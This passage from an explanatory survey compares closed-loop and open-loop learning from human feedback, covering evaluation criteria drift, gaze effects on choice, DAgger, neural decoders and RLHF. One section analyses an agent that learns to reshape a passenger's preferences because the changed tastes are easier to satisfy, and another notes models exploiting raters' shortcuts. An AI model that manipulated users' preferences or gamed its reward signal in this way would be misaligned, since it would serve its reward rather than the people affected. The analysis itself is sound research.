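That last assumption can fail when people judge language models. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a model's outputs (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). The model's task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria and graded some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selected checks to match their grades.

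The researchers saw what they call *criteria drift*: participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but worked out those criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", which came up only because the model handled hashtags inconsistently. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," that participant said.

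Several people changed earlier grades. Even the two who had graded outputs before choosing any criteria later refined their criteria, so a short practice round may not be enough to settle a standard. But the study was small, and most participants worked on a task the researchers supplied. People who know exactly what they need from their own product might change their minds less.

Criteria drift differs from the case of the virtual dog, where the trainers had the same goal throughout and only their expectations differed. The practitioners were still deciding on their goal, so adjusting their early grades for the model's usual behaviour could not bring those grades up to date. They had to grade the early outputs again.

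### When is a moving standard a mistake?

A changed standard is most clearly an improvement when the person compares both cases and wants to correct the earlier judgement to match the later one. The practitioners who revised their grades did roughly this. Treating their final criteria as noise around the original ones would discard what they had learned.

The proper-noun rule is harder to classify. If the extracted names were meant for a rough summary, the two participants may have realised that their first rule was needlessly strict. If the names were meant for a database that accepts only proper nouns, the participants had merely got used to the model's mistakes. Shankar and colleagues describe people as reinterpreting criteria to fit the model's behaviour, which is compatible with both explanations. Showing the same participants outputs from a more accurate model could test this. If they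 went back to requiring proper nouns throughout, their leniency probably came from seeing the earlier model's outputs. A second test could give two groups the same outputs in a different order and check whether they end up with the same criteria.

Some standards shouldn't depend on the user's experience with the agent. A passenger may stop minding that the car passes cyclists closely, but the cyclists are in as much danger as before. Here, a minimum distance in metres is a better guide than the passenger's reactions.

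Asking people to be consistent doesn't solve the problem either. One of the practitioners twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades, not because they thought it was bad. Such grades make a dataset look more reliable, but they train the system on a standard the person has already given up.

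## Does directing people's gaze change what they want, or only what is measured?

People are slightly more likely to choose something they have looked at longer, at least when they have no strong preference. An agent that influences where people look can therefore influence their choices. If it also learns from those choices, its engineers need to know whether the extra looking changed what people want or only what they picked.

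Engineers can in principle subtract a measurement effect, such as the extra looking time when the car drives slowly past a statue. They can't correct for a preference change this way, because the interest the car is meant to learn has changed.

In an intermediate case, looking at an item longer might lead a person to choose it without changing how much they enjoy it. The person really did choose the item, but for a learning agent this is a measurement effect, because a dataset of such choices would record a preference the person doesn't have.

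### Faces, snacks and posters

Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, tracked people's eyes while they decided which of two faces was more attractive. At first people looked at both faces about equally. In the hardest comparisons, the chance that they were looking at the face they were about to choose rose to 83% by the moment of decision. The researchers called this shift the *gaze cascade*.

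To test whether looking also affects the choice, the experimenters alternated pairs of faces that a participant had rated about equally, showing one face for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300. In the main version, the faces appeared on opposite sides of the screen, so participants had to move their eyes to follow them.

| Display | People | Chose the face with the longer viewing time |
|---|---|---|
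| Opposite sides, 2 repetitions | 15 | 51.2% |
| Opposite sides, 6 repetitions | 15 | 59.0% |
| Opposite sides, 12 repetitions | 13 | 59.2% |
| Both faces in the centre, 6 repetitions | 10 | 45.8% |
| Opposite sides, eyes kept on the centre, 6 repetitions | 10 | 49.8% |
| Opposite sides, choosing the rounder face, 6 repetitions | 10 | 51.8% |

Only the two results at 59% differed significantly from chance. Shimojo and colleagues conclude that moving the eyes to a face matters, and that time on screen alone is not enough. But with ten people in each control group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of exposure.

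Later experiments used the same timing, with six alternations, for choices that had consequences. Participants ate one of the foods they had chosen or received one of the posters by post. Each pair again contained two items that the participant had rated almost equally.

| Items | People | Change in the chance of choosing the left item when it was on screen longer | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk food | 60 | +7.3 points | 0.068 |
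| Unusual foods, neutral or liked | 105 | +11.2 points | 0.047 |
| Unusual foods, disliked | the same 105 | −7.0 points | 0.04 |
| Art posters | 98 | +9.7 points | 0.003 |

On this scale, the 59% for faces would be a change of 18 points, so the effect on food and posters was smaller.

The effect reversed for disliked foods, which included Spam and baby food. Longer viewing therefore seems to have strengthened whatever opinion people already had, rather than simply making them like things more. The reversal also makes it unlikely that participants were just picking the item they thought the experimenters favoured.

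These displays were well suited to producing an effect because participants saw only one item at a time. *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases* reports on 50 adults who chose between foods, with either both foods in view or only the one they were looking at. The bias was about half as large when both were visible, as items would be on a street. The experiments also gave one item three times as much viewing time as the other, whereas the simulated car kept its targets in view only about 20% longer.

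The bias can be larger when people are hurried or distracted. In *Relative Visual Saliency Differences Induce Sizable Bias in Consumer Choice*, Mormann, Navalpakkam and colleagues found that when people chose food quickly, how much an item stood out visually mattered more than how much they liked it. The bias grew when participants did another mental task at the same time, and it was particularly strong when they had no clear favourite.

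### How a look could tip a choice

The best-known explanation is the *attentional drift-diffusion model*, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) set out in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*. It describes a decision between two items as a running score that starts at zero and moves up and down with random noise. At +1 the person chooses the left item, and at −1 the right. The average movement per millisecond, called the *drift*, depends on where the person is looking:

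- looking left: *d* × (left value − θ × right value)
- looking right: *d* × (θ × left value − right value)

The rate constant *d* sets how fast evidence builds up. The discount θ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that an item keeps while the person looks at the other one.

Suppose both items have a value of 1, θ is 0.3, and the person spends 60% of the time looking left. The drift is 0.7*d* while they look left and −0.7*d* while they look right. The average drift is 0.6 × 0.7*d* − 0.4 × 0.7*d* = 0.14*d*, so the score tends towards the left item even though the items are equally good. If both values are −1, the average drift becomes −0.14*d*, which matches the reversal for disliked foods.

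If the average drift is treated as constant, the fitted values of *d* and the noise imply that the person chooses the left item about 53% of the time when both items are worth 1, and about 67% of the time when both are worth 5. Gaze can also outweigh a small difference in value. If the left item is worth 0.8 and the right item 1, the drift favours the left one once the person spends just over 60% of the looking time on it.

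Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to 39 people who each made 100 choices between snacks while an eye tracker followed their gaze. A discount of 0.3 fitted the group's data significantly better than a discount of 1, the value at which gaze has no influence. Individual estimates averaged 0.52 and varied a lot. People chose where to look, so the fit alone doesn't show that looking caused the choices. The researchers' main argument for causation was that, apart from the first and last looks, the length of a look hardly depended on how much the person liked the item.

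### Do people choose what they look at, or look at what they have chosen?

Krajbich himself has since helped weaken that argument. In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) reanalysed several datasets of food choices and found that two of the model's predictions fail.

In the model, as in the example above, gaze has more influence when both items are valuable, so the last look should predict the choice better for two attractive snacks than for two dull ones. In four datasets, the link either showed no significant trend or became weaker as the snacks got better. The model also predicts that people who pick the snack they had rated lower will have spent especially long looking at it, since the extra looking has to make up for the lower rating. The researchers found no significant such difference in any dataset they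 tested.

One proposal is that some of the looking comes after the decision. A person settles on a snack, looks at it, and presses the key a moment later. This explains the gaze cascade and the tendency to choose the last item viewed, but not all of the link between total looking time and choice. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze probably reflects both the decision and its aftermath. Looking after the decision also can't explain the results with faces, foods and posters, because the experimenters had set those viewing times before anyone chose.

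Where people look may have only a small effect on what they choose. *The Power of Attention* describes an experiment in which 100 people made choices that affected others while the options appeared in sequences copied from the eye movements of people who had decided freely. Guided attention accounted for at most 11% of the link between attention and choice, and changed about 1.2% of choices overall.

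If people mostly look at what they have already chosen, an agent can use their gaze as evidence of the choice but gains little influence by redirecting it. But people may choose an item for reasons other than liking it. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) asked 31 hungry people sometimes which of two snacks they wanted to eat and sometimes which they wanted to avoid. When choosing which to avoid, people looked longer at the snack they liked less. A car that treated looking as liking would therefore get a passenger's preference backwards when the passenger was deciding which of two buildings they disliked more.

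Uncertainty can also attract gaze. In *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) calculated where a person should look to choose well without wasting time. The best policy is to look at options that seem valuable but whose value is still uncertain. A long look at a statue may therefore mean that the passenger hasn't made up their mind about it.

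### Choosing the moment to ask

An agent might also bias an answer by choosing when to ask, without directing anyone's gaze. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*. Participants heard statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and looked freely at two possible answers on a screen. The computer had secretly picked one answer at random as the target. It asked for a decision once the person had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250. Twenty people chose the target 58.2% of the time, and 21 people in a repeat of the experiment chose it 55.4% of the time.

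If a person didn't meet both thresholds within three seconds, the computer prompted them for an answer anyway, and the main analysis excluded those trials. Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, describe a critique by Newell and Le Pelley (2018), who argued that this exclusion could produce the result by itself. Suppose people have firm views, favouring the target in 50 of 100 trials and opposing it in the other 50. In 20 of the trials where they oppose it, they look at it so briefly that time runs out. People then choose the target in 50 of the remaining 80 trials, or 62.5%, even though the timing influenced nobody. Newell and Le Pelley found no effect on moral judgements once they included the timed-out trials.

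Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that their effect survived this check. Falandays and Spivey suspected that the moral questions had divided the original participants but not those in the later study, who may have had firmer opinions. They therefore chose questions that split a pilot group roughly in half, and tested 56 students. The students chose the target 62.7% of the time without the timed-out trials, but only 52.3% with them. The second figure was significantly above 50% in a simple test, but not in an analysis that allowed for differences between people and between questions (p = 0.087).

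Even if the remaining two points are real, they needn't mean that anyone's moral views changed. Someone wavering between two answers may give the one they are considering when asked. A product that controls when it requests a rating could get more favourable answers in the same way, and its engineers could prevent this by randomizing the timing of requests.

### How long does the influence last?

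The gaze experiments provide little evidence about whether people's wants changed, because participants had to choose within seconds of the last picture. They don't show whether people enjoyed the snack more because they had looked at it longer, or would have picked it again a week later. Close choices are unstable even when no one manipulates people's gaze. In one such test, nine people judged the same pairs of faces on two consecutive days and changed their minds in 23% of cases.

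Repeated exposure is more likely to cause lasting change. In experiments on the *mere exposure effect*, people like unfamiliar things, such as Chinese characters, more after seeing them briefly several times. The situation of a passenger who rides past the same statues every morning is closer to these experiments than to a single choice between two snacks.

Repeated contact with an AI system can also change how people judge things when they answer on their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot report experiments with 1,401 participants. In one of them, people judged whether arrays of 12 faces were on average more sad or more happy. The first group answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. Such amplification is common when labels are noisy, because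 when the right answer can't be determined from the input, the best guess is always the more frequent answer.

New participants then did the task with the network. In each trial, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. The share of "more sad" responses among their initial answers rose from about 50% before the interaction to about 56% during it. The bias grew more than when people saw other people's answers.

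The experiment covered only one pass through the feedback loop, because the network learned from one group and influenced another. If engineers had retrained the network on the second group's answers, the training data would have been more biased than the first time. They could still have detected the bias because an array of faces has a correct answer, whereas there is no correct answer against which to check a passenger's taste in statues.

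### Which preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning so that the person's reward function can change, partly in response to what the agent does. The paper shows that an agent trained as if preferences were fixed may be rewarded for changing them in ways the person wouldn't want.

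Suppose that each day the car can take either the direct route, which the passenger always values at 6, or a tour of the statues, which the passenger values at 3. After 30 days of tours, the passenger comes to value them at 8. Over 60 days, tours earn 30 × 3 + 30 × 8 = 330 points and the direct route earns 360. Over 90 days, tours earn 570 and the direct route 540. A car that plans three months ahead will therefore choose the tours, despite a month of complaints, because they produce a passenger who is easier to please. A company that earns money from the tours would have a further reason to allow this.

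The answer depends on whose preferences the car serves, the earlier passenger's or the later one's:

| Preferences that count over 90 days | The car's choice | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | Direct route | Rules out changes that the passenger would welcome |
| Those held on each day, added up | Tours | Rewards the car for creating tastes that are easy to satisfy |
| Those at the end | Tours | A successful manipulation justifies itself |
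| Today's, with no planning ahead | Direct route | The car can still change tastes by accident, and can't plan useful things that take time |
| Those the passenger would have had without the car | Direct route | Nobody can observe them |
| All of them, acting only where they agree | Direct route | Blocks much that would be helpful |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight formal versions of such rules. They find that each one either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious, and they suspect that no simple solution exists.

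Asking the passenger for permission doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on when the car asks. The passenger would refuse the tours on the first day but welcome them on the ninetieth. The first answer is harder for the car to manufacture because it comes before any tours. It also means more if the passenger knows at the time that a month of tours will probably change their mind.

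## Do agents learn better from closed-loop or open-loop data?

Agents usually learn better from closed-loop data, mainly because such data cover the situations that the agent's own mistakes create. The size of the advantage is harder to establish because, in many comparisons, the closed-loop agent also had more data, more of a person's time or a better starting model. For example, OLIVE's tests on recordings and in live play differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the loop. In much of the recent work on language models, a fixed model also replaces the person, so there is no attention for the agent to influence.

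### How small driving errors add up

In *imitation learning*, an agent learns to do what an expert would do. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, is open-loop. For example, engineers record a person driving and train a policy to predict the driver's actions from what the driver saw.

Recordings of an expert driver are useful to the car only while it drives like the expert. If it turns slightly too late and ends up near the edge of the lane, the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, because the expert rarely drove there. The car is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it somewhere even less familiar.

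In a simple worst case, the car has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers from its first one. Over 100 steps, it gets about 37 steps wrong on average, compared with one for a car that recovers immediately.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a closed-loop method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

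1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain and repeat.

If the car drifts towards the edge of the lane, the next dataset therefore shows how to steer back.

The theory gives limits on how much worse than the expert behaviour cloning and DAgger can do. If the agent has a chance ε of a wrong action at each of *T* steps, and each step costs at most 1, the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most *T*²ε. For DAgger, the limit is about *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the limit is 100 for cloning and, if *u* is 1, about 1 for DAgger.

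The bound for cloning allows even total failure in this example, since that is what a cost of 100 over 100 steps means. DAgger's lower bound depends on mistakes being easy to repair. If one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, *u* could be close to 100 and the advantage disappears. DAgger also needs enough rounds of training, and it has to reach the 1% error rate in the situations its own policy gets into, which may be harder than reaching it on the expert's drives, as cloning must.

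Ross and colleagues tested behaviour cloning (open-loop) and DAgger (closed-loop) on a kart-racing game with a human expert. Each method received about one lap of labelled images per round. Extra laps hardly helped behaviour cloning because the expert's laps were so similar. After 15 rounds, the DAgger policy no longer fell off the track. Both methods received the same number of labels, so the difference came from where the labels were collected.

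Later theory narrows the gap. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning's extra cost can also grow in proportion to *T* instead of *T*², provided that training uses the logarithmic loss and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. They also show that, without further assumptions about the policies, labels collected while the learner drives can't improve on this in general. The hundredfold difference in the example is therefore between two guarantees, and the difference for an actual car could be much smaller.

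### Why the person needs full control

DAgger's theory assumes the expert can return the right action on request. But human drivers steer by feedback, turning the wheel and adjusting as they see how the car responds. If the learner is driving while the person supplies labels, turning the wheel may not affect the car. If control switches back and forth, the car may seem to respond late. The person may then turn harder than they would in a normal car, and the exaggerated movement becomes a training label. This is a measurement effect, because the recorded steering changes without any change in where the driver thinks the car should go.

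Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019) designed HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) to avoid this. The learner drives until the person decides to take over. The person then has full control until the car is safe again, and new labels come only from these takeovers. In simulated and real driving, HG-DAgger performed better than both behaviour cloning and DAgger.

HG-DAgger produces cleaner labels, but the situations it covers depend on the person noticing trouble, so automation complacency can leave gaps in the dataset.

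*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2017) found that people's corrections of a robot they weren't controlling could be highly inconsistent. In the paper's simulations, collecting labels on the robot's own behaviour helped simple linear models, but the advantage disappeared with more flexible ones. A flexible model can copy the expert closely enough to stay in familiar situations, so it needs fewer examples of how to recover from mistakes.

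### Why calibration without feedback doesn't match use

Neural interfaces have a similar problem, and the user also behaves differently once the decoder is running. The user never sees a decoding error during open-loop calibration, but in use the cursor strays and the user tries to correct it. The cursor also responds differently from an arm, and its movement doesn't produce the usual sensations of limb position.

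Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023) explain in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* that predicting recorded movements more accurately doesn't necessarily make a decoder easier to use. Designs that made a cursor move more like a familiar physical object have improved control even when they predicted recorded movements less accurately.

In *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012) used closed-loop data to refit a decoder for two monkeys with electrodes in the motor cortex. In their method, ReFIT, the monkeys first moved a cursor with an arm, and the researchers fitted an initial decoder to the brain activity. The monkeys then controlled the cursor through that decoder, and the researchers trained a replacement on the new recordings.

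The second set of recordings showed where the cursor had gone, which often wasn't where the monkey wanted it to go, so the researchers changed the labels. They kept the cursor's speed but turned each recorded movement to point straight at the target. When the cursor was on the target, they assumed the monkey wanted it to stay still. ReFIT thus resembles DAgger, with a rule instead of an expert supplying the corrected action. The researchers applied the rule only to training data, so the finished decoder received no information about where the targets were.

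| Measure | Standard decoder | ReFIT |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acquire a target | At least twice ReFIT's | About half the standard decoder's |
| Performance compared with the monkey's own arm | – | 75–85% |
| Success within five seconds | 95% | Over 99% |
| Success within two seconds, targets anywhere on the screen | Below 40% | Over 98% |

The standard decoder took only modestly longer to touch a target, but it often overshot and had to come back. This fits the explanation that it learned little about stopping from calibration on smooth arm movements.

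The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closed-loop data, however, because ReFIT also corrected for the influence of the cursor's position on brain activity. Gilja and colleagues report that both changes contributed. The method has still worked in other settings. *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* reports that two monkeys controlled virtual fingers better with ReFIT, mainly because the fingers circled their targets less. In *Clinical translation of a high performance neural prosthesis* (Gilja, Pandarinath and colleagues, 2015), researchers adapted the monkey-tested system for two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes paralysis.

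Decoder quality also affected how long the monkeys would work. When targets could appear anywhere on the screen, one monkey used ReFIT continuously for over 90 minutes, but the researchers couldn't get the monkeys to work for more than 30 minutes with the standard decoder. An agent that performs badly may therefore collect too little data to improve.

### Decoders that keep adapting

ReFIT retrains the decoder once on closed-loop data and then leaves it unchanged. *Closed-loop decoder adaptation* keeps updating the decoder while the user is in control. Orsborn, Dangi and colleagues (2012) tested a version called SmoothBatch in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation on Intermediate Time-Scales Facilitates Rapid BMI Performance Improvements Independent of Decoder Initialization Conditions*. Every one to two minutes, SmoothBatch fitted new settings to the latest data and averaged them with the old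 ones.

One monkey started with decoders of very different quality, some with arbitrary settings. Across 56 sessions, it took an average of about 13 minutes for performance to rise from almost no successful movements to more than eight a minute. The monkey continued to perform well after the decoder stopped adapting. Data collected during use can therefore make up for a useless starting model. But the monkey was practising throughout, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the decoder's learning and how much from the monkey's.

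The labels can matter as much as the timing. ReFIT's rule corrects the direction of a movement but keeps the decoder's speed, which may be badly wrong early in training. Shanechi, Orsborn and Carmena (2016), in *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling*, instead estimated both from a model of what the brain is trying to achieve. The model chooses commands that minimise the total, over time, of

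(distance to target)² + *w*ᵥ × (speed)² + *w*ᵣ × (size of command)²

The weights *w*ᵥ and *w*ᵣ set the importance of stopping at the target and saving effort in the model. In experiments with one monkey over 89 days, decoders trained on the model's estimates performed better than those trained with the ReFIT rule. Performance also leveled off sooner when the decoder was updated every five milliseconds instead of in batches. ReFIT and batch updating were also closed-loop, so the improvement came from better labels and faster updates.

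### What happens when practice is equal?

Igual and Igual (2024), in *Simultaneous Three-Degrees-of-Freedom Prosthetic Control*, came closer to separating the effect of feedback. Ten able-bodied people and three with limb deficiencies used muscle signals from the forearm to control an object's horizontal position, vertical position and size. They trained in three ways:

| Training | Targets | Feedback during training |
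|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 targets, each needing one movement | None |
| Combined movements | 6 single-movement targets, then 20 needing two or three movements at once | None |
| Co-adaptive | The same 26 targets | User sees the controller's output during the 20 combined targets |

On the hardest test targets, which needed all three movements at once, the average completion rate rose from 53% with basic training to 65% with co-adaptive training. There were eight such targets, so people completed about one more on average. (The abstract calls the better protocol "open-loop", but the methods and results show that it was closed-loop.)

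The co-adaptive group of targets also covered more of what the test required. The cleanest test of feedback is the comparison between the two protocols with 26 targets, in which the co-adaptive version scored higher. However, the researchers report that neither combined targets nor co-adaptation made a significant difference by itself. The experiment therefore supports using both together but doesn't show how much of the 12-point gain came from closing the loop.

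In *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* (De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi, 2020), twenty people controlled a cursor with arm movements, which sensors turned into eight signals. A short recording of each person's free movement determined how the signals initially moved the cursor. Both groups of ten practised for 18 minutes. One group kept the initial mapping, while for the other the mapping gradually shifted towards the movements each person was using most.

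Both groups saw the cursor throughout practice, so the experiment separates the effect of retraining the controller from the effect of giving the user feedback. With equal practice, people who trained in closed loop with the adaptive mapping ended up closer to the target after two seconds, even when the cursor was invisible during that time. But they didn't reach targets significantly faster, and both groups had an average error of 1.4 centimetres when following a moving target, which they hadn't practised.

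### Can a fixed decoder do as well?

*Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) argues that a decoder doesn't need to adapt if engineers choose it well. If a user and an adaptive decoder eventually settle on a good combination, engineers could in principle have calculated that final decoder in advance and let the user learn it from the start. Under this argument, adapting together is one way to search for a good combination, and it can't find a better one than an ideal search would.

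The conclusion holds only if engineers know how noisy the brain signals are, what the user is trying to do and which patterns of activity the user can learn, and if the user learns the best strategy for the fixed decoder. Merel and colleagues point out that adaptive methods depend on similar, usually unstated, assumptions.

In one experiment, four people used body movements to drive simulated brain signals, which a decoder turned into cursor movements. The obvious way to steer, such as moving a hand sideways to move the cursor sideways, used noisier signals than a less obvious movement did. Participants generally reached more targets with a precomputed decoder that favoured the clearer signals than with one based on their natural movements. The experiment shows that people can learn an unfamiliar decoder within minutes. Both decoders were fixed, though, so it doesn't show how an unfamiliar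 decoder compares with an adaptive one.

Monkeys can learn fixed decoders too. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena kept a decoder unchanged while monkeys practised over many days. According to Lebedev's (2017) commentary on the paper, the decoder used only 10 to 15 neurons, and the monkeys' brain activity settled into a stable pattern that gave accurate control. The monkeys even learned decoders in which the researchers had randomly reassigned the neurons' weights.

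A fixed decoder gives the user something stable to learn. Dadarlat and colleagues report that completely retraining the decoder every day disrupts this learning, while occasional adjustments still let users develop lasting skill. But recorded signals also drift over months, so a good fixed decoder can become a poor one. *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics*, a review, gives this drift as its main argument for recalibrating during use.

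If the user and the decoder both adapt, the speeds at which they adapt have to suit each other. Suppose the cursor lands two centimetres left of the target. The user learns to aim two centimetres further right, but the decoder shifts its output by the same amount at the same time, so the cursor lands two centimetres right of the target. If both fully correct again, it lands two centimetres to the left again.

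In this simplified case, the next error is the current error multiplied by 1 − *p* − *q*, where *p* is the share that the user corrects and *q* the share that the decoder corrects:

| User corrects | Decoder corrects | Next error, starting from 2 cm left |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 1 cm left |
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 100% | 25% | 0.5 cm right |
| 100% | 100% | 2 cm right |

A decoder that suits a slow learner may therefore make a fast learner overshoot. This is the same overshooting that a negative loop gain causes. Dadarlat and colleagues note that models of co-adaptive interfaces can become unstable when the learning rates don't match. That evidence comes from models, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often it happens to users.

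### Fresh preferences and old ones

Designers can also train an agent by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on comparisons between short clips of an agent's behaviour. They normally kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved, but they also gave an early demonstration of what happens when the comparisons stop too soon.

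"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes a test in which all the human comparisons between clips of an agent's behavior were collected at the start of training. Some agents playing the video game Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. Early clips come from a poor player, so they show many lost points and few good attacks. A reward model trained on them can learn that missing the ball is bad without learning how to score.

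The test varied when the comparisons arrived, so it shows that fresh data can cover behaviour missing from old data. Because the program derived the answers from the game's score, the test did not measure whether a human judge would have got bored during the rallies.

In an early language-model study with human raters, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training gave the best results for summarising text. But it also made the software more complicated and the raters' work harder to check, and they recommended alternating between batches of data collection and training instead. Their summarising models had largely learned to copy sentences from the source, and they suspected that raters favoured copying because it was easy to check. New human judgements can give a model repeated opportunities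 to exploit such a shortcut.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their models roughly weekly with new human comparisons. They also compared training on an early dataset with training on a mixture of the same size that included comparisons of newer models' answers. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the mixture, which is good evidence that newer data helps when people are the judges. The newer models' better answers probably explain much of the gain, but the judges may also have become more practised or demanding, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

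### When "online" training has a fixed judge

Recent studies use the terms *online* and *offline*. In offline training, a language model learns from a fixed set of answers. In online training, it keeps generating new answers, and a judge scores them. The judge is often a frozen reward model, in which case the training is still open-loop with respect to people.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online (closed-loop) and offline (open-loop) training in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*. Models can score higher just by moving further from their starting point, so the researchers compared models that had moved equally far. Online training performed better. Differences in data coverage or quality couldn't fully explain the gap, and using larger models didn't remove it. Models trained offline were better at telling which of two answers was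 preferred, but worse at writing good answers.

The model may not need a new judgement after every update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline training, fully online training and a "semi-online" method that only periodically updated the model generating the answers. On mathematics and general instructions, the semi-online and online methods performed similarly and clearly beat offline training. A program could check the mathematics, and a reward model scored the other answers. The result suggests that training in rounds can retain most of the benefit of online training, at least when the judge's standards stay the same between rounds.

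*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why new answers help even when the reward model contains no human information beyond the original dataset. For many tasks, judging an answer is easier than writing one. A model can therefore learn a fairly simple judge from limited data and then search for answers that the judge scores highly, which is easier than learning to write good answers directly from the same data. On this account, some of the advantage of online training comes from practice against a judge, without further human input.

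New judgements can still make training more efficient. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the language model as simulated choices arrived. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. It also selected comparisons the reward model was uncertain about and changed the training rule in other ways, so the tenfold reduction doesn't come from closing the loop alone.

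These experiments can show that a model benefits from answering questions its old data didn't cover. They can't measure attention effects, because a fixed judge, like the oracle in the SPARQ experiment, doesn't tire, change its standards or come to like a model's style. The advantage of fresh data could be larger or smaller with human judges.

### Replacing the trainer after ten minutes

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) combined live human feedback with a simulated trainer. Fifty people watched an agent play a bowling game, look for treasure in a maze or chase another player. They moved a mouse up and down a scale to give continuous feedback, which the system added to the game's reward. A second model learned to predict each person's feedback. After ten minutes, it replaced the person and trained the agent for another ten.

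On the two maze tasks, the success rate of GUIDE's agents was up to 30% higher than that of agents trained only on the game's reward. GUIDE's agents also beat an improved version of TAMER that received the same amount of human time. In bowling, the methods performed about equally well. The comparison with reward-only training held training time equal, but only GUIDE used a person's time, so it shows the value of human feedback as a whole rather than the closed loop specifically. The comparison with TAMER doesn't isolate the loop either, because people gave live feedback in both systems.

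The simulated trainer's feedback depends only on the situation and the agent's action, unlike the feedback from the people who trained the virtual dog. In the earlier stopping example, the passenger's feedback on a moderate stop went from about +5 to about −5 as the car improved. A simulator trained equally on feedback from before and after the improvement would predict zero, a rating the passenger never gave. After the passenger left, it would keep predicting zero however much the car changed.

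Zhang and colleagues gave examples of the simulator making sensible predictions about behaviour that wasn't in its training data. They didn't report how its scores compared with those the same people would have given during the second ten minutes. GUIDE therefore shows that a short period of human attention can help an agent, but not how long the simulator remains accurate.

### How the designs compare

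The last four columns of this table show whether the agent's behaviour during training can affect new human data through each effect. The entries are based on how the designs work, because few of the experiments measured the effects directly. "No" doesn't mean the original data were unbiased.

| Design | Situations covered | Human cost | Reproducibility | Selection | Measurement | Judgement | Preference change |
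|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Those the expert met | Demonstrations, once | High; data are reusable | No | No | No | No |
| DAgger | Those the learner gets into | Many labels in every round | Low; data depend on the learner | Yes | Yes, if the controls don't respond normally | Possible | Unlikely |
| HG-DAgger | Those in which the person takes over | Constant watching | Low | Yes, through what the person notices | Reduced by full control | Yes, in when to take over | Unlikely |
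| Decoder calibrated without feedback | Scripted movements | One session, repeated if signals drift | High | No | No | No | No |
| Decoder updated during use | Actual use, including corrections | User present for every update | Low; user and decoder both change | Yes | Yes, as the user changes their signals | Unlikely with set targets | Unlikely with set targets |
| Fixed preference dataset | Older behaviour | Comparisons, once | High | No | No | No | No |
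| New answers, fixed judge | Current behaviour, if the judge can still assess it | None after the judge is trained | High | No | No | No | No |
| New answers, human judges | Current behaviour | New comparisons in every round | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| GUIDE | Current behaviour, with simulated feedback after ten minutes | Ten minutes per person | Low with the person, higher with the simulator | Only while the person takes part | Only while the person takes part | Only while the person takes part | Possible while the person takes part |

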